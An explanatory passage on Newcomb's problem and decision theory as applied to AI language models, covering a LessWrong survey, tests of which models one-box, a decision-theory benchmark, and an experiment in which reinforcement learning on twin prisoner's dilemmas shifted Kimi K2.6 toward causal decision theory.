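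One-boxing is far more popular among people who follow the AI safety debate online. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note, cites a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 LessWrong users in which one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about nine to one. Yudkowsky's essays helped found the forum, so many users may have joined because they already agreed with him.

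### Language models and Newcomb's problem

Researchers have also put these problems to AI language models. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors found that models that answered factual questions about decision theory correctly were more likely to one-box, as were models that scored higher on general tests. The informal study *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) summarises that result and adds a test of seven newer models, all of which one-boxed. All six that answered a question about a smoking gene chose to smoke, as FDT recommends.

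Changing the stakes gave less consistent results. With $1,001 in the opaque box instead of $1 million, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an evidential value of about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. DeepSeek's model and Grok both calculated these values, but only DeepSeek's model switched to two-boxing.

The benchmark that grew out of the 2024 work has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to one-box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of the 407 correctly. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI. So the best models can now work out what each theory recommends. When researchers asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory is correct, each chose functional decision theory (FDT) in all 100 attempts.

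This correlation may reflect how the models were trained. They learned from text that includes many one-boxers' arguments, and developers then trained them further on what people liked. The correlation is reversed among philosophers, where specialists are more likely than their colleagues to two-box. Neither correlation can establish which answer is right.

Training can also change a model's answer without giving it any argument. The Kimi note describes training Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on prisoners' dilemmas against copies of itself. Two copies that cooperate get 1 point each, and two that defect get 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The training scored each of 16 attempts against the other 15 and reinforced those that scored above average. If eight attempts cooperate, each of them averages about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07, so the training favours defection,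 even though all 16 would score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory when asked in the abstract. On the benchmark's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from EDT's recommendation to CDT's, and two changed the other way. The experiment used an artificial set-up to make the effect easy to detect, and it doesn't show how large the effect would be in ordinary training.
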